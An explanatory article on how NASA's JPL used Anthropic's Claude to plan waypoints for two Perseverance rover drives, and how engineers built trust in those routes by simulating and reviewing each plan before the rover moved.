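Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows the planned and actual routes of the second drive in one image. Between waypoints, the rover's navigation software, AutoNav, steered it around obstacles. Deep Space 1 also had a program called AutoNav, but it did a different job. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a display that helps rover planners understand why the rover's software chose one path over the alternatives. JPL and Anthropic describe nothing comparable for Claude's choice of waypoints.

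### Trust in the route

The team seems to have trusted these drives mainly because it had an explicit plan that it could test. The whole route was in a language that the team's tools could run, so the engineers could simulate it, compare it with other pictures and change one part of it before the rover moved. They could have done the same with a colleague's route, although they could also have asked the colleague about it.

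The waypoints were still explicit goals, but at a lower level. Each was a place for the rover to reach, and AutoNav calculated how to steer there. Writing the waypoints down did not make it easier to see why Claude had chosen them.

This approach requires time and people to review each plan. Remote Agent had neither between finishing a plan and starting it, and Perseverance's On Board Planner makes new schedules many times a sol without anyone approving them. Engineers have to gain most of their confidence in such systems before the flight, as the Perseverance team did in its test campaign, or provide an automatic check on board.

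Remote Agent's testers could use its rules to choose further tests, but engineers have no such rules for Claude. Two successful routes are therefore weak evidence that a third will succeed on different ground, and each new route needs its own simulation and review. Anthropic says JPL's engineers expect Claude to halve the time needed to plan a route. That saving will last only if checking a route remains much quicker than drawing one.
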